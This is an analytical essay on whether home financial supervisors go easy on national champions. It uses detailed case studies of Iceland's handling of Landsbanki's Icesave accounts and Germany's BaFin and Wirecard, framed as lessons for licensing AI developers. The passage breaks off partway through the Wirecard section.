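# Home-Regulator Leniency Toward National Champions in Finance, and What It Implies for AI Licensing

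## Home supervisors, national champions and forbearance

A financial supervisor is a public authority that licenses banks and similar firms, then checks whether they stay solvent and obey the rules. Nearly all supervisors are national bodies, but the largest firms do business in dozens of countries. A saver in London can hold an account with a bank that only officials in Reykjavik examine closely. A firm's home supervisor is the authority of the country where it has its head office and licence, and its host supervisors are the authorities of the other countries where it does business.

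Home supervisors answer to governments that may want a domestic firm to prosper, and when a firm with foreign customers fails, part of the loss falls on people abroad. Critics have suspected home supervisors of leniency after several scandals, including the 2008 failure of Landsbanki, the Icelandic bank behind the Icesave savings accounts, and the 2020 collapse of the German payments company Wirecard. In such cases, the supervisor may have protected the firm, missed the problem, or lacked the means to stop it.

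Proposals for AI licensing raise the same suspicion. They would require a developer to get a public authority's approval before training or releasing a powerful AI model, and for most developers that authority would belong to their own government. How far does the record of financial supervision support the fear that states would approve models from their own AI laboratories without real scrutiny?

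### What a supervisor does

Legislators write most financial rules, and supervisors apply them firm by firm. The nearest thing to a world standard for supervision is *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), which sets out 29 principles from the Basel Committee, the international body where banking supervisors agree on common standards.

Before a bank opens, the licensing authority checks who owns it, whether its directors are competent and honest, what it plans to do and whether it has the money to do it, and can refuse a licence. Once open, the bank sends in regular reports on its condition. Because the bank writes these reports itself, the supervisor is supposed to verify them by sending its own inspectors or hiring outside experts.

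Much of the checking concerns capital and liquidity. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. Losses reduce it before they reach depositors, so supervisors require a minimum. Liquidity is the cash, and assets quickly convertible into cash, that a bank needs when customers want their money back. A bank that falls short can face an order to fix the shortfall, a ban on paying dividends, fines, the removal of its managers and finally the loss of its licence.

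The Basel Committee wants supervisors to be free from interference by government or industry. It also asks for laws that guard against undue delay in corrective action without limiting the supervisor's discretion to act. These last two aims can conflict because supervisors need discretion to deal with bank problems that seldom fit a rule exactly, but they can also use it to delay action.

### Branches, subsidiaries and the passport

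A bank that wants customers abroad can open a branch, which is legally part of the bank, or set up a subsidiary, which is a separate company under the host country's law. Customers rarely notice the difference, but it determines which country's supervisor they depend on.

Suppose Northbank, a bank from country A, opens a branch in country B and collects €100 million from savers there. The deposits are pooled with the rest of the bank's funds. Northbank then has €500 million in loans and other assets, €480 million in debts (including the new deposits) and €20 million in capital. It lends heavily to property developers in A and loses €60 million, which leaves €440 million to meet debts of €480 million. If all creditors rank equally, the savers in B lose about eight cents on each euro, unless A's deposit guarantee fund pays them. B's supervisor had no authority over the loans that caused the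 loss.

Suppose instead that Northbank collects the same money through a subsidiary in B with €8 million of its own capital, and that B's rules limit a bank's lending to its parent to a quarter of its capital. At most €2 million can then go to A. When Northbank fails, the subsidiary writes off the €2 million, still has €6 million of capital and can repay every saver. The subsidiary might also have made bad loans in B, or suffered a run when savers lost trust in the parent. But in that case B's supervisor would have licensed the subsidiary, seen its books and had the power to act, and the savers could hold their own authorities to account.

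Two Icelandic banks made opposite choices about whether to hold British deposits in a branch or a subsidiary. *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (Iceland's Special Investigation Commission, 2010) reports that Landsbanki kept Icesave in a London branch because a branch could move money to the rest of the group more easily than a subsidiary, which British limits on large exposures would have restricted. Kaupthing also began its British internet accounts in a branch, but moved them to a subsidiary after the British media took an interest in how Iceland's guarantee fund would treat depositors.

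International guidelines for dividing supervisory work date from 1975. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), which bankers call the Concordat, replaced the first version and divides the work as follows.

| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency (do assets exceed debts?) | Mainly the home supervisor | Home and host jointly |
| Liquidity (can it pay withdrawals now?) | First the host, with the home supervisor watching the whole bank | Mainly the host |

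The Concordat is a set of recommendations without the force of law. The Committee recommended that a host that thought a foreign bank's home supervision was inadequate should discourage the bank from operating on its territory, forbid the bank from doing so if the host had the power, or attach conditions.

Inside Europe the host has given up most of that freedom. Under the passport, a bank licensed in one member state may operate in all the others, and Iceland takes part through the European Economic Area. The European Union (2013) set out the current rules in its Capital Requirements Directive. A bank that wants to open a branch elsewhere notifies its home supervisor, which remains responsible for the bank's soundness wherever it operates. In an earlier directive, the European Union (2000) left hosts responsible, in cooperation with the home supervisor, for branches' liquidity until common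 rules were in place.

Hosts still have some defences:

- A host can tell the home supervisor that a bank is breaking the rules or is about to. The home supervisor must then act without delay. If it does not, the host can go to the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, which must decide within 24 hours if it takes up the case.
- In an emergency the host can act first and may even suspend payments. It may not favour its own depositors over creditors elsewhere, and its measures lapse once the home authorities begin to reorganise the bank.
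- Where a branch matters locally, for instance because it holds more than 2% of the country's deposits, the host can have it designated as significant. The designation entitles the host to more information and leaves the division of responsibilities as it was.

A weakness of the ordinary complaint procedure is that the host must identify a breach from information supplied by the home supervisor. If the home supervisor has not looked for breaches, or has found one and not reported it, the host may have no grounds for a complaint until there is an emergency.

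### Champions, forbearance and capture

A national champion is a firm whose success its home government treats as a national interest. Some governments pick champions deliberately, through subsidies or arranged mergers. In other countries, a bank grows until a region's jobs, tax revenue and credit depend on it, and ministers begin to take foreign criticism of the bank as criticism of the country. Champion status gives the politicians a supervisor answers to a motive for leniency, but it does not show that the supervisor was lenient.

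Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to apply a rule or sanction that it knows the facts would justify. A supervisor that fails to discover a bank's losses is therefore not forbearing. Forbearance can range from giving a bank an extra six months to raise capital to staying silent for years about losses that are common knowledge within the authority. It is sometimes defensible, because a bank in temporary difficulty may recover if left alone, and forcing it to sell assets in a falling market can turn a small loss into a large one. But a bank with little capital left has a strong incentive to gamble, since its owners keep the gains and others bear most of the losses.

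Supervisory capture means that a supervisor has come to serve the firm's interest instead of the public's. The most commonly suspected cause is the "revolving door", the movement of staff between supervisors and banks. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the Basel Committee, found mixed empirical evidence on revolving doors.

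Capture is only one possible explanation when a supervisor fails to act, and the others are often more mundane. The supervisor may not have known, because the firm lied convincingly or because nobody checked. It may have known of a problem but lacked the staff or legal power to follow it up. Nesti (2025), drawing on 60 assessments of national supervisors between 2012 and June 2023, reported that on-site inspection was the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies, and pointed to limited resources. The International Monetary Fund's *Good Supervision* (2023) lists inadequate powers and unclear mandates among the obstacles to better supervision, along with a lack of independence.

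Officials may also be lenient out of concern for the local economy. An official who goes easy on a bank because closing it would starve local firms of credit may owe the bank nothing and sincerely believe she is serving the public. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence that this happens. It found that state supervisors in the United States were more lenient than federal ones towards the same banks, and attributed the gap to the different weight each gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. It found no support for the idea that state officials were serving their own careers. Concern for national prestige works in a similar way, though it is harder to measure.

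Finally, the supervisor may be afraid to close a large bank. Withdrawing its licence can start a run on other banks, and an official who sets off a crisis will be remembered for longer than one who let a problem drift. Badev and colleagues conclude from the literature that the remedy is a credible procedure for winding up a failing bank, together with deposit insurance. Supervisors who can close a bank in an orderly way have one less excuse for leaving it open.

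### Four questions for every case

These explanations blur into one another in practice. A government fond of its champion may keep the supervisor short of inspectors, so that what looks like a lack of staff is really a political choice. Ignorance can be convenient too. A staff note that the International Monetary Fund published in 2010, *The Making of Good Supervision*, separates the ability to supervise from the will to do so, and a supervisor without the will may take care not to find out. Four questions help to keep the explanations apart:

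1. Did the supervisor know, or hold information from which it should have known?
2. Could it act, in law and with the people it had?
3. Was it softer on this firm than it would have been on others, such as a foreign or a smaller one?
4. If so, why?

Inquiries after a scandal can usually establish what the supervisor knew and what powers it had, because files and statutes survive. They are much worse at establishing whether the supervisor was more lenient with the firm than it would have been with others, because that requires a comparison, which a single collapse does not provide. The best comparisons come from places where the law happens to put different supervisors over similar banks, or has them take turns supervising the same bank.

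Whether a home supervisor missed a failure or shielded the firm matters because the two problems need different remedies. If the supervisor was fooled, a foreign or international supervisor with the same reports and the same number of inspectors would probably have been fooled too, so moving the decision elsewhere gains little and the money is better spent on auditors and inspections. If the supervisor knew and held back, more inspectors will only produce more findings that it does not act on. The decision then has to move to someone with less to lose, or outsiders need a way to override it. A list of scandals that does not separate the two kinds of failure supports neither remedy. It also cannot show that home supervisors are biased, because firms also fail under supervisors with no stake in them.

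### How much proof capture needs

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss have proposed the strictest test in common use. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated or consistent diversion of regulation from the public interest to the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish it, an investigator has to do three things:

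- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A result that suits the industry therefore doesn't prove capture. It could come from a mistake, from coincidence or from a rule that served the public and happened to help some firms. Evidence of motive isn't enough either. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their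 regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted they would. They find evidence of industry intent elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator they regard as perhaps the closest thing to a proven case.

They apply the same bar to "cultural capture", in which officials who deal with an industry every day come to think as it does, perhaps without noticing. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public still does better with the regulation than without it, and under strong capture it would do better to scrap or replace the whole arrangement. The form most relevant to lenient supervision is what they call corrosive capture, where firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. (The older theory worried more about firms that used regulation to keep competitors out.)

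Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. The risk is considerable in a study of home supervisors, because evidence of intent lies in private meetings and phone calls and usually comes out only when an inquiry can question the people involved. Failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that it did not occur.

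Carpenter and Moss's definition also leaves out a case central to the worry about national champions. If a finance minister presses a supervisor for leniency out of pride in a bank that never asked for it, the definition doesn't count this as capture, because the industry did nothing. Savers abroad lose just as much. Such a case is more accurately called forbearance, and proving it requires evidence that the supervisor knew, could have acted and chose not to, rather than evidence about the firm.

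## Iceland and Landsbanki's Icesave accounts, 2006 to 2008

In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, began offering British savers an internet account called Icesave. The bank failed two years later, and the British and Dutch deposit guarantee schemes paid savers whom a small fund in Reykjavik should have covered first. The fullest account of what went wrong comes from the Special Investigation Commission (2010), which Iceland's parliament created in December 2008. Its members were a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and a lecturer from Yale. They questioned ministers, central bankers, supervisors and bankers in person, and could check the answers against minutes, letters and the transcript of a recorded telephone call. They questioned the British supervisor by letter, so the record is more detailed on the Icelandic side.

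Kaarlo Jännäri, a retired head of Finland's financial supervisor, also examined Iceland's supervision, at the Icelandic government's invitation and as a condition of its rescue by the International Monetary Fund. His *Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland* (2009) is less critical of the officials than the Commission was a year later.

### Deposits the central bank could not repay

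Around the beginning of 2006, rating agencies and analysts complained that the Icelandic banks held too few deposits for the amount they lent. Icelandic savers could not fill the gap, so the banks sought deposits abroad. Landsbanki offered its Icesave accounts through a London branch, which left it free to move the money around the group. Because it used a branch, Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) was the accounts' main supervisor, and Iceland's Depositors' and Investors' Guarantee Fund was responsible for roughly the first €20,900 of each saver's money.

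Icesave topped British tables of the best savings rates for much of 2007. According to the Special Investigation Commission, the accounts held about £775 million at the end of 2006, grew by some £338 million a month through 2007 and peaked at £4.9 billion in January 2008.

By mid-2007 the London branch owed depositors £5.5 billion, including the larger sums it took from companies and public bodies, while Iceland's central bank had foreign currency reserves of £1.2 billion. A central bank can normally rescue a sound bank from a run by lending it cash, but the Central Bank of Iceland could create only krónur, and depositors would want pounds. The Commission held that the danger should have been obvious to the Central Bank by mid-2007 at the latest. Landsbanki built up about £1 billion of easily sold securities to meet withdrawals, but late in 2007 it used them as collateral to borrow from the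 European Central Bank.

The guarantee fund was no better prepared. At the end of September 2008 it had assets of 13 billion krónur, which the Special Investigation Commission's *The Depositors’ and Investors’ Guarantee Fund and Deposit Guarantees in general* puts at less than 0.41% of the deposits in Icelandic banks.

The commissioners found no sign that any Icelandic authority had assessed how stable the Icesave deposits were or how they might affect the country's financial system, either at the launch or afterwards. They also did not find that the FME or the Central Bank had reacted to the growth in 2007. The Central Bank had stopped collecting deposit figures broken down by branch, which one of its governors, Eiríkur Guðnason, later called a bad mistake.

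### The spring run and the plan that lapsed

After the British mortgage lender Northern Rock ran short of cash in the autumn of 2007, British journalists began to look for other banks that might endanger savings, and by February 2008 they had turned to Iceland's. Savers withdrew close to £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of the total, between 10 February and 22 April. On 3 March Davíð Oddsson, the chairman of the Central Bank's governors and a former prime minister, said on British television that the Icelandic banks were so sound that the state would probably never have to cover their deposits. According to the Central Bank's draft minutes, Landsbanki's joint chief executive Sigurjón Árnason said on 30 March that the Icelandic banks had very little chance of getting through. On 1 April Oddsson told the prime minister and the foreign minister that £193 million had gone since the weekend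 and that Landsbanki could survive six more such days.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the host supervisor, and European rules gave it a role in supervising the branch's liquidity. It had largely given up that role under a concession, meant to last until 2011, that left the branch's liquidity to the parent bank in Reykjavik, under the FME's supervision. In March 2008 the FSA told Landsbanki that it now saw reason to end the concession. The two also discussed moving Icesave into Heritable Bank, Landsbanki's British subsidiary, which would put the savers under the British guarantee scheme.

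A subsidiary needs its own assets to back its deposits. Árnason testified that the FSA wanted Landsbanki to transfer about 20% of the whole bank's assets to Heritable in a single transaction, to back deposits of nearly £5 billion. Landsbanki's lawyers expected the safest legal route, through a British court, to take six months.

On 4 April Landsbanki described the transfer to the FSA as urgent. Then the run stopped, deposits began to rise and the newspapers lost interest. On 24 April the bank wrote that the transfer was part of its medium or longer-term strategy. The FSA noted the change and turned to liquidity. On 29 May it revoked the concession and required Landsbanki to keep a reserve of 5% of its instant-access deposits, about £110 million, at the Bank of England, but it did not limit how much of the rest the bank could send to Iceland.

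The Commission found no document or clear testimony that any Icelandic authority had formally asked Landsbanki to move the accounts that spring, or had demanded a timetable. The commissioners also write in the same chapter that the authorities did request a transfer early in 2008, which is compatible with this finding only if the request was informal. The Central Bank's governors apparently assumed that the work was under way until 14 July, when Landsbanki's chief executives told them that preparations had not begun. In March the Central Bank had lowered the reserves it required against deposits in foreign branches, to match the European Central Bank's rules. It was not obliged to do so, and the Commission thought a sharp increase would have been one way to discourage the branches.

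Landsbanki then repeated the arrangement in the Netherlands, opening Icesave to Dutch savers through its Amsterdam branch on 29 May, the day the FSA revoked its concession. The Commission called the choice of a branch nearly incomprehensible, since Dutch law would apparently have let a subsidiary send money to its parent. Árnason said a subsidiary took longer to set up and the bank had started too late. By 1 September the Dutch accounts held €1.4 billion.

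### The summer negotiations

In July the FSA raised the transfer again and pressed harder for it. On 8 July it sent Landsbanki a list of what it believed the two had agreed: Icesave would move into a subsidiary by the end of the year, deposits would stay below £5 billion until then, and the bank would keep its instant-access rates out of the best-buy tables. Landsbanki agreed to reopen talks about a transfer but refused the cap and any restriction on its rates. The FSA threatened to use its legal powers. On 28 July the bank accepted the cap and agreed to double its reserve to 10%.

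The deposits would need assets to back them once they moved to Landsbanki's subsidiary Heritable. Landsbanki wanted an exemption from the British rule on large exposures so that Heritable could lend the money back to its parent. The British guarantee scheme would then have been responsible for protecting the savers while Landsbanki kept much of their money. The FSA refused the exemption on 5 August and told Landsbanki to draw up a new plan using assets from elsewhere in the group.

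Landsbanki's chief executives went to the Central Bank the same day. They proposed that it accept £2.5 billion from Heritable and lend the same sum straight back to Landsbanki, with the bank's loans as collateral. Halldór Kristjánsson, the other chief executive, later admitted that the proposal was meant to get around the British rule. The sum was almost a third of Iceland's annual output, and the Central Bank did not agree. Guðnason testified that when he asked Árnason why the bank needed such an arrangement, Árnason replied that the foreign supervisor did not understand the loans. Guðnason said he then asked whether the supervisor was stupid or the loans were bad, and Árnason answered, "Probably both."

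Another Central Bank official, Sturla Pálsson, recalled Árnason telling him in June that the British would not accept Landsbanki's loans as backing for Icesave. Pálsson took this to mean that nobody would, "except perhaps the Icelandic FME". Both men were speaking in 2009, when they had good reason to blame others. If they remembered correctly, the Central Bank had heard from Landsbanki's own chief executive that an outside supervisor would probably reject its loans. The Commission found no sign that the Central Bank then examined the loans or had anyone else do so.

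By 15 August the FSA wanted much more. It called for a plan to halve the instant-access deposits by the end of the year, an end to their marketing and a 20% cash reserve, and warned that it might otherwise wind down Landsbanki's British retail deposits. In September Landsbanki offered to move assets in two stages, each worth about 10% of the bank. It argued that moving any more in one year might breach its loan covenants, promises that let lenders demand early repayment if broken. The FSA rejected the plan on 17 September because Heritable would temporarily have owed savers more than its assets could cover.

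### What the FME told the British and the Dutch

The FME did not seriously take part in these negotiations until late July. The Commission reconstructed the FME's contacts with the FSA and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and supervisor, from letters, memoranda and testimony.

| Date in 2008 | To | What the FME conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | FSA, by telephone | The FSA had acted very quickly and given Landsbanki short notice, although the two had only recently agreed on liquidity. By its director general's account, the FME also complained of too little consultation, doubted that a cap on deposits fitted European law and asked for some leeway above the cap. |
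| 11 August | FSA, by letter | The FME wanted to discuss a temporary exemption for Landsbanki from the British large-exposure rule. |
| 15 August | DNB, by e-mail | The Dutch idea of restricting deposits came as a surprise, and the FME knew of no argument that could justify it. Landsbanki's business was "healthy", its capital strong and its stress-test results good. |
| 20 August | FSA, by letter | Landsbanki urgently needed the exemption. |
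| 2 September | Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, in person | The FME's chairman agreed that a subsidiary was the safest solution, but asked for flexibility and a reasonable time to move the assets. He added that Iceland's banks had passed the FME's stress tests. |
| 2 September | The head of DNB, in person | The FME's director general agreed to look for ways to slow the growth of the Dutch deposits. |
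| 19 September | FSA, by letter | The FSA had not cooperated enough, and should consult the FME before sending Landsbanki any recommendation or decision. |
| 24 September | DNB, by e-mail and in person | The FME passed on Landsbanki's own proposals for the Dutch branch. |

The two sides dispute the last entry. Dutch officials said that Jónas Fr. Jónsson, the FME's director general, had told them he fully agreed with the bank's letter. Jónsson denied expressing any opinion on it.

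The Commission concluded that, in dealing with the FSA, the FME had above all presented and supported Landsbanki's point of view. Landsbanki wrote to the FME on 17 August to complain about the FSA's demands, and the FME pressed for the exemption three days later. On 19 September Landsbanki asked for help with the FSA, and the FME sent its letter to London the same day. Landsbanki also prompted the meeting with Darling by asking the Icelandic business minister to take up its cause. Kristjánsson testified that if British politicians were pressuring the FSA, he thought it was time for some political pressure from Iceland. At the meeting, the Icelandic delegation in effect asked Britain to let Heritable go short of assets for a period, by as much as £2.5 billion on the Commission's estimate, and to bear any resulting loss.

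In private, the FME's leaders were more worried. Jónsson told Central Bank officials on 7 July that moving the British deposits into a subsidiary was the most important task. On 31 July he told a committee of senior Icelandic officials that the FSA had reason to worry about the period before the transfer. He also thought it lucky that the press had not picked up a British parliamentary committee's discussion of Iceland's guarantee fund. Tryggvi Pálsson, a Central Bank official at the same meeting, praised the FSA for limiting what the Icelandic state might owe.

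None of this proves that the FME knew Landsbanki was insolvent when it vouched for the bank to the Dutch. Jónsson and a colleague told the Commission that the e-mail of 15 August was based on the bank's results for the first half of 2008, which looked good. But those results were Landsbanki's own figures, and the Dutch had asked mainly about the guarantee fund and the Central Bank's ability to help in a run, neither of which could be judged from the bank's reported capital.

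### Collapse and freeze

On 29 September Iceland's government announced that it would take a 75% stake in Glitnir, another of the three big banks. Credit ratings fell, lenders closed credit lines, and, according to Jännäri, savers withdrew some £500 million from Icesave over the following week.

On Friday 3 October the FSA used its formal powers for the first time, ordering Landsbanki to raise its cash reserve to 20% of instant-access deposits by Monday and to cut those deposits to £1 billion by the end of the year. That evening the European Central Bank (ECB) told Landsbanki to repay €400 million, when the bank had been counting on borrowing another €400 million. The ECB relented on Sunday, but by then savers had asked to withdraw another £318 million over the weekend. On Sunday evening the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, told Landsbanki that its London branch had run out of money.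 He said the FSA would have to close the branch to savers unless £200 million arrived the next morning.

On Monday Landsbanki asked the Central Bank of Iceland for help. The governors refused because they had just lent to Kaupthing, the largest of the three banks, and believed that more money for Landsbanki would be wasted. The London branch closed that evening with about £1.5 billion still in instant-access accounts. Shortly before midnight Iceland's parliament gave the FME the power to take over failing banks, and on 7 October the FME took control of Landsbanki. At 10.10 the next morning the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain, and certain assets of the Icelandic authorities, under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001.

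### Incapacity or protection

The FME was a weak supervisor. Jännäri counted about 60 staff in early 2009, up from about 45 two years before, and only half of them worked on banks. The banks had grown much faster, from assets of less than Iceland's annual output at the end of 2000 to more than eight times annual output at the end of 2006. More than a quarter of the FME's staff left in 2006, and many of the best went to the private financial sector. Supervised firms funded the FME through fees, and the industry had used a consultative committee and lobbying to hold down increases in its budget, so the banks were at least partly responsible for its weakness.

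Jännäri also thought that the FME lacked the legal power to stop the banks' expansion. Icelandic officials need a clear legal basis to act, and the European passport gave banks a right to open branches. In 2006 a working group proposed wider powers for the FME to intervene in a crisis, but the government did not bring a bill to parliament until the crisis arrived. Jónsson gave the Commission a similar defence, saying that the FME could forbid a new branch only if it had reason to think the bank's management or finances were unsound, and that Landsbanki then had strong ratings and capital.

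The Commission accepted that the law limited the FME but thought the FME could have done more within those limits. Under the Icelandic act on financial supervision, the FME had to check that banks followed sound business practices and could act when they did not. The commissioners found it inexcusable that the FME had not opened an investigation by late summer 2008, when savers could withdraw more than €1 billion in Amsterdam and the FSA was demanding changes in London. One FME official had understood that Landsbanki would get any euros it needed by swapping krónur, although the market for those swaps had been partly inactive since March.

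Set against the four questions, the evidence is uneven. On knowledge, the FME had the essentials by the spring: the size of the accounts, the run and the weakness of the guarantee fund. It probably did not know how bad the loans were, and it did not look. It could have acted, though not with full force. A letter demanding a plan for the transfer needed neither a large staff nor a new law, and the Icelandic authorities had shown that they could lean on a bank. In January 2008, after urging from them, Kaupthing and the sellers cancelled its purchase of a Dutch bank that would have almost doubled its size. (Raising the money would have been hard by then in any case.)

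It is much harder to establish whether the FME was softer on Landsbanki than it would have been on another bank. The FSA demanded far more of Landsbanki in the same months, but it was protecting British savers, while the FME was trying to prevent a failure that could bring down Iceland's financial system. A good supervisor in the FME's position might also have pleaded for time. Foreign supervisors told Jännäri they felt the Icelandic authorities had protected the banks and played down others' worries. The FME and the Central Bank rejected this criticism as unfair.

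Governments of different parties had backed the banks' growth, and Jännäri reports that the public virtually regarded the bankers as national heroes, which might explain the silence in 2007. In the summer of 2008, fear of a collapse seems to have mattered more. But fear alone does not explain why the FME took its positions so directly from Landsbanki's requests, or why the Commission found that the FME had made no proposal of its own for a quick transfer. Incapacity explains well why the FME failed to notice the danger in 2007, but by August 2008 it was advocating for the bank. The timing of the letters also shows that the industry sought the favour, as the strictest test of capture requires, but it does not show that the FME would have acted differently without being asked.

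### The hosts' share of the blame

The FSA had given up its main tool while Icesave was growing fastest. Anyone in Britain could see from the best-buy tables that an Icelandic bank was bidding hard for savings, yet the concession lasted until May 2008, more than a year and a half after the launch and after a run had taken place. The 5% reserve that replaced it was small, given that savers had just withdrawn a fifth of the deposits in ten weeks. From July the FSA correctly identified the problem and pressed hard, but it didn't use its formal powers until 3 October. Landsbanki had lawyers' opinions that some of the FSA's demands went beyond what a host regulator could order, which may help explain the FSA's caution.

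The Dutch central bank (DNB) had no national champion to protect, but it did less than the FSA under the same European directive. In May 2008, when the British run was already public knowledge, DNB let Landsbanki's Amsterdam branch join the Dutch guarantee scheme to top up the Icelandic cover. In August it told Landsbanki that it would not tolerate more deposits, but it believed it had no legal power to stop them. A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 2009 that DNB could have ordered the branch to stop expanding. The Icelandic commissioners agreed, provided that Dutch law had properly adopted the directive. According to Jónsson, DNB also declined Landsbanki's offer of regular reports on the whole bank's liquidity.

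### Did foreign governments make it worse?

Many Icelandic officials and bankers thought foreign authorities had hastened the disaster they were trying to prevent. In a memorandum of 16 August, the Central Bank of Iceland wrote that the FSA's action seemed "destined to bring about the chain of events that it sets out to avoid". Landsbanki calculated that the FSA's terms amounted to losing about 60% of its instant-access deposits in four months, with nothing to replace them. Árnason told the Commission he had often suspected that the FSA did not really want responsibility for the savers.

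The argument has some force for the summer, because a bank short of cash does become weaker when a supervisor orders it to shrink. But the FSA made its demands in private correspondence, and the final run followed the Icelandic government's announcement about Glitnir. Landsbanki never met the target of halving its deposits, so that demand cannot have drained the bank of cash. The Commission concluded that nothing could have saved the bank in October, because the market for krónur had closed, the European Central Bank would not lend more and the Central Bank of Iceland did not have enough foreign currency.

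The asset freeze did not cause Landsbanki's failure, because it came after the London branch had closed and the FME had taken over the bank, but it may well have made the aftermath worse. Kaupthing has a stronger grievance, because on 8 October the FSA put its British subsidiary into administration, which in Jännäri's account effectively brought down the parent too. The FSA had found the subsidiary in breach of its liquidity rules.

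### Who owed the depositors

On 6 October 2008 Iceland's prime minister promised that deposits in Iceland were safe, and the financial regulator, the FME, moved them into new banks. Savers in the foreign branches got no such promise. The British and Dutch deposit-guarantee schemes compensated them, and the two governments then demanded that Iceland's guarantee fund repay the minimum cover of €20,887 per saver, with the Icelandic state guaranteeing the repayment. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011.

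The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein follow European Economic Area rules, took Iceland to the EFTA Court. The court dismissed the case in January 2013. It held that the European directive required a state to set up a guarantee scheme and see that it worked properly, but not to pay savers itself when a crisis of that size overwhelmed the scheme. The court also rejected the claim that Iceland had discriminated against foreign savers, because domestic savers had kept their money through the move to new banks and had never drawn on the guarantee fund.

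The judgment concerned the state's debt and did not settle whether the FME had supervised Landsbanki properly. It suggests that, under the law of the time, a home state could avoid part of the cost of covering deposits its supervisor had allowed to grow. Icelandic officials could not count on that in 2008, and they disagreed about the state's liability. Oddsson insisted that there was no state guarantee unless parliament enacted one, while Tryggvi Pálsson warned in July that covering the deposits could bankrupt the treasury. That risk gave Iceland a selfish reason to move Icesave out of the branch quickly, but it did not make the FME stricter.

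## BaFin and Wirecard, 2015 to 2020

On 22 June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had recorded as cash in the Philippines probably did not exist. Three days later it filed for insolvency. Wirecard had joined in September 2018 the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* in the Austrian newspaper Kurier.

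Landsbanki's supervisor never looked closely at the bank's loans, but German examiners twice examined Wirecard's accounts after journalists had published allegations against the company. Journalists had described much of what was wrong before Wirecard collapsed, some of it five years earlier. The home supervisor was the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin), which answers to the Finance Ministry. In early 2019 BaFin banned investors from placing new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on the company. Those two acts are the main reason people suspect BaFin of protecting a national champion.

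The most detailed account of how the authorities checked Wirecard's books is the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency that coordinates national securities supervisors. Reviewers from ESMA and national authorities finished it in about ten weeks, using files, questionnaires and video interviews. They did not assess BaFin's policing of short selling and market abuse, or the work of Wirecard's auditor, EY. Steven Maijoor, ESMA's chair at the time, told the European Parliament in his *Introductory statement* (2020) that ESMA could not open a breach-of-law investigation under the EU's accounting regulation, so it assessed the German authorities against its own guidelines.

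### Profits from three partners

A shop that accepts card payments needs an acquirer, a licensed firm that settles the payments with the card networks and passes the money to the shop. Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary with a German banking licence, did this in Europe. Wirecard said that it had no licences of its own outside the EU and therefore relied on partner companies there, an arrangement called third-party acquiring. Wirecard recorded the whole fee that merchants paid as its own revenue and the partner's share as a cost.

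Wirecard's subsidiaries also promised to cover the partners' losses, such as those from reversed payments. Large sums supposedly sat in trustee-managed accounts as security. Wirecard could therefore report high profits from the partners and still explain why the cash was not in its own bank accounts.

Wirecard's reported revenue rose from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on internal documents, that three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines had supplied more than half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Investors could not have learned this from the published accounts. According to figures that ESMA took from the German examiners, the questionable partners brought in a gross profit of about €250 million in the first half of 2018, slightly more than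 the whole group's €245 million in earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

### Two authorities and a gap between them

Germany split responsibility for checking listed companies' accounts between BaFin and a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP). FREP was an association of about 15 experienced accountants and auditors. It chose most of the companies it examined by rotation or at random, and the rest because of a known risk. Companies took part voluntarily. FREP could question only people the company named, and needed the company's consent even to speak to its auditor.

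BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company if it had specific indications of an accounting error. It could take over an examination if the company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work. A further rule applied to banks and insurers. The arrangement seems to have worked reasonably well for honest mistakes. By FREP's count, companies refused to cooperate in only 33 of 1,537 examinations over 15 years.

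Fraud by a company's top managers was much harder for FREP to deal with, because its evidence came from the people under suspicion. FREP told ESMA's reviewers that it could not ask outsiders whether a contract was genuine, and that it had only €400,000 a year for special investigations. It thought BaFin should have stepped in if it suspected fraud, because BaFin knew how little FREP could do and so had grounds for substantial doubts. BaFin replied that allegations of manipulation gave it no right to take over. It argued that fraud was also FREP's responsibility, because the legislature had set up FREP in response to accounting scandals. It added that its own accounting team could not have demanded account information from banks, and that forensic work was the public prosecutor's job.

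On 1 October 2015, BaFin and FREP had discussed the investigation of suspected crimes, but they came away with different accounts of what they had agreed. FREP understood that the process was not designed to investigate such crimes, while BaFin understood that it was not designed to investigate them fully, so FREP would still have to begin investigating.

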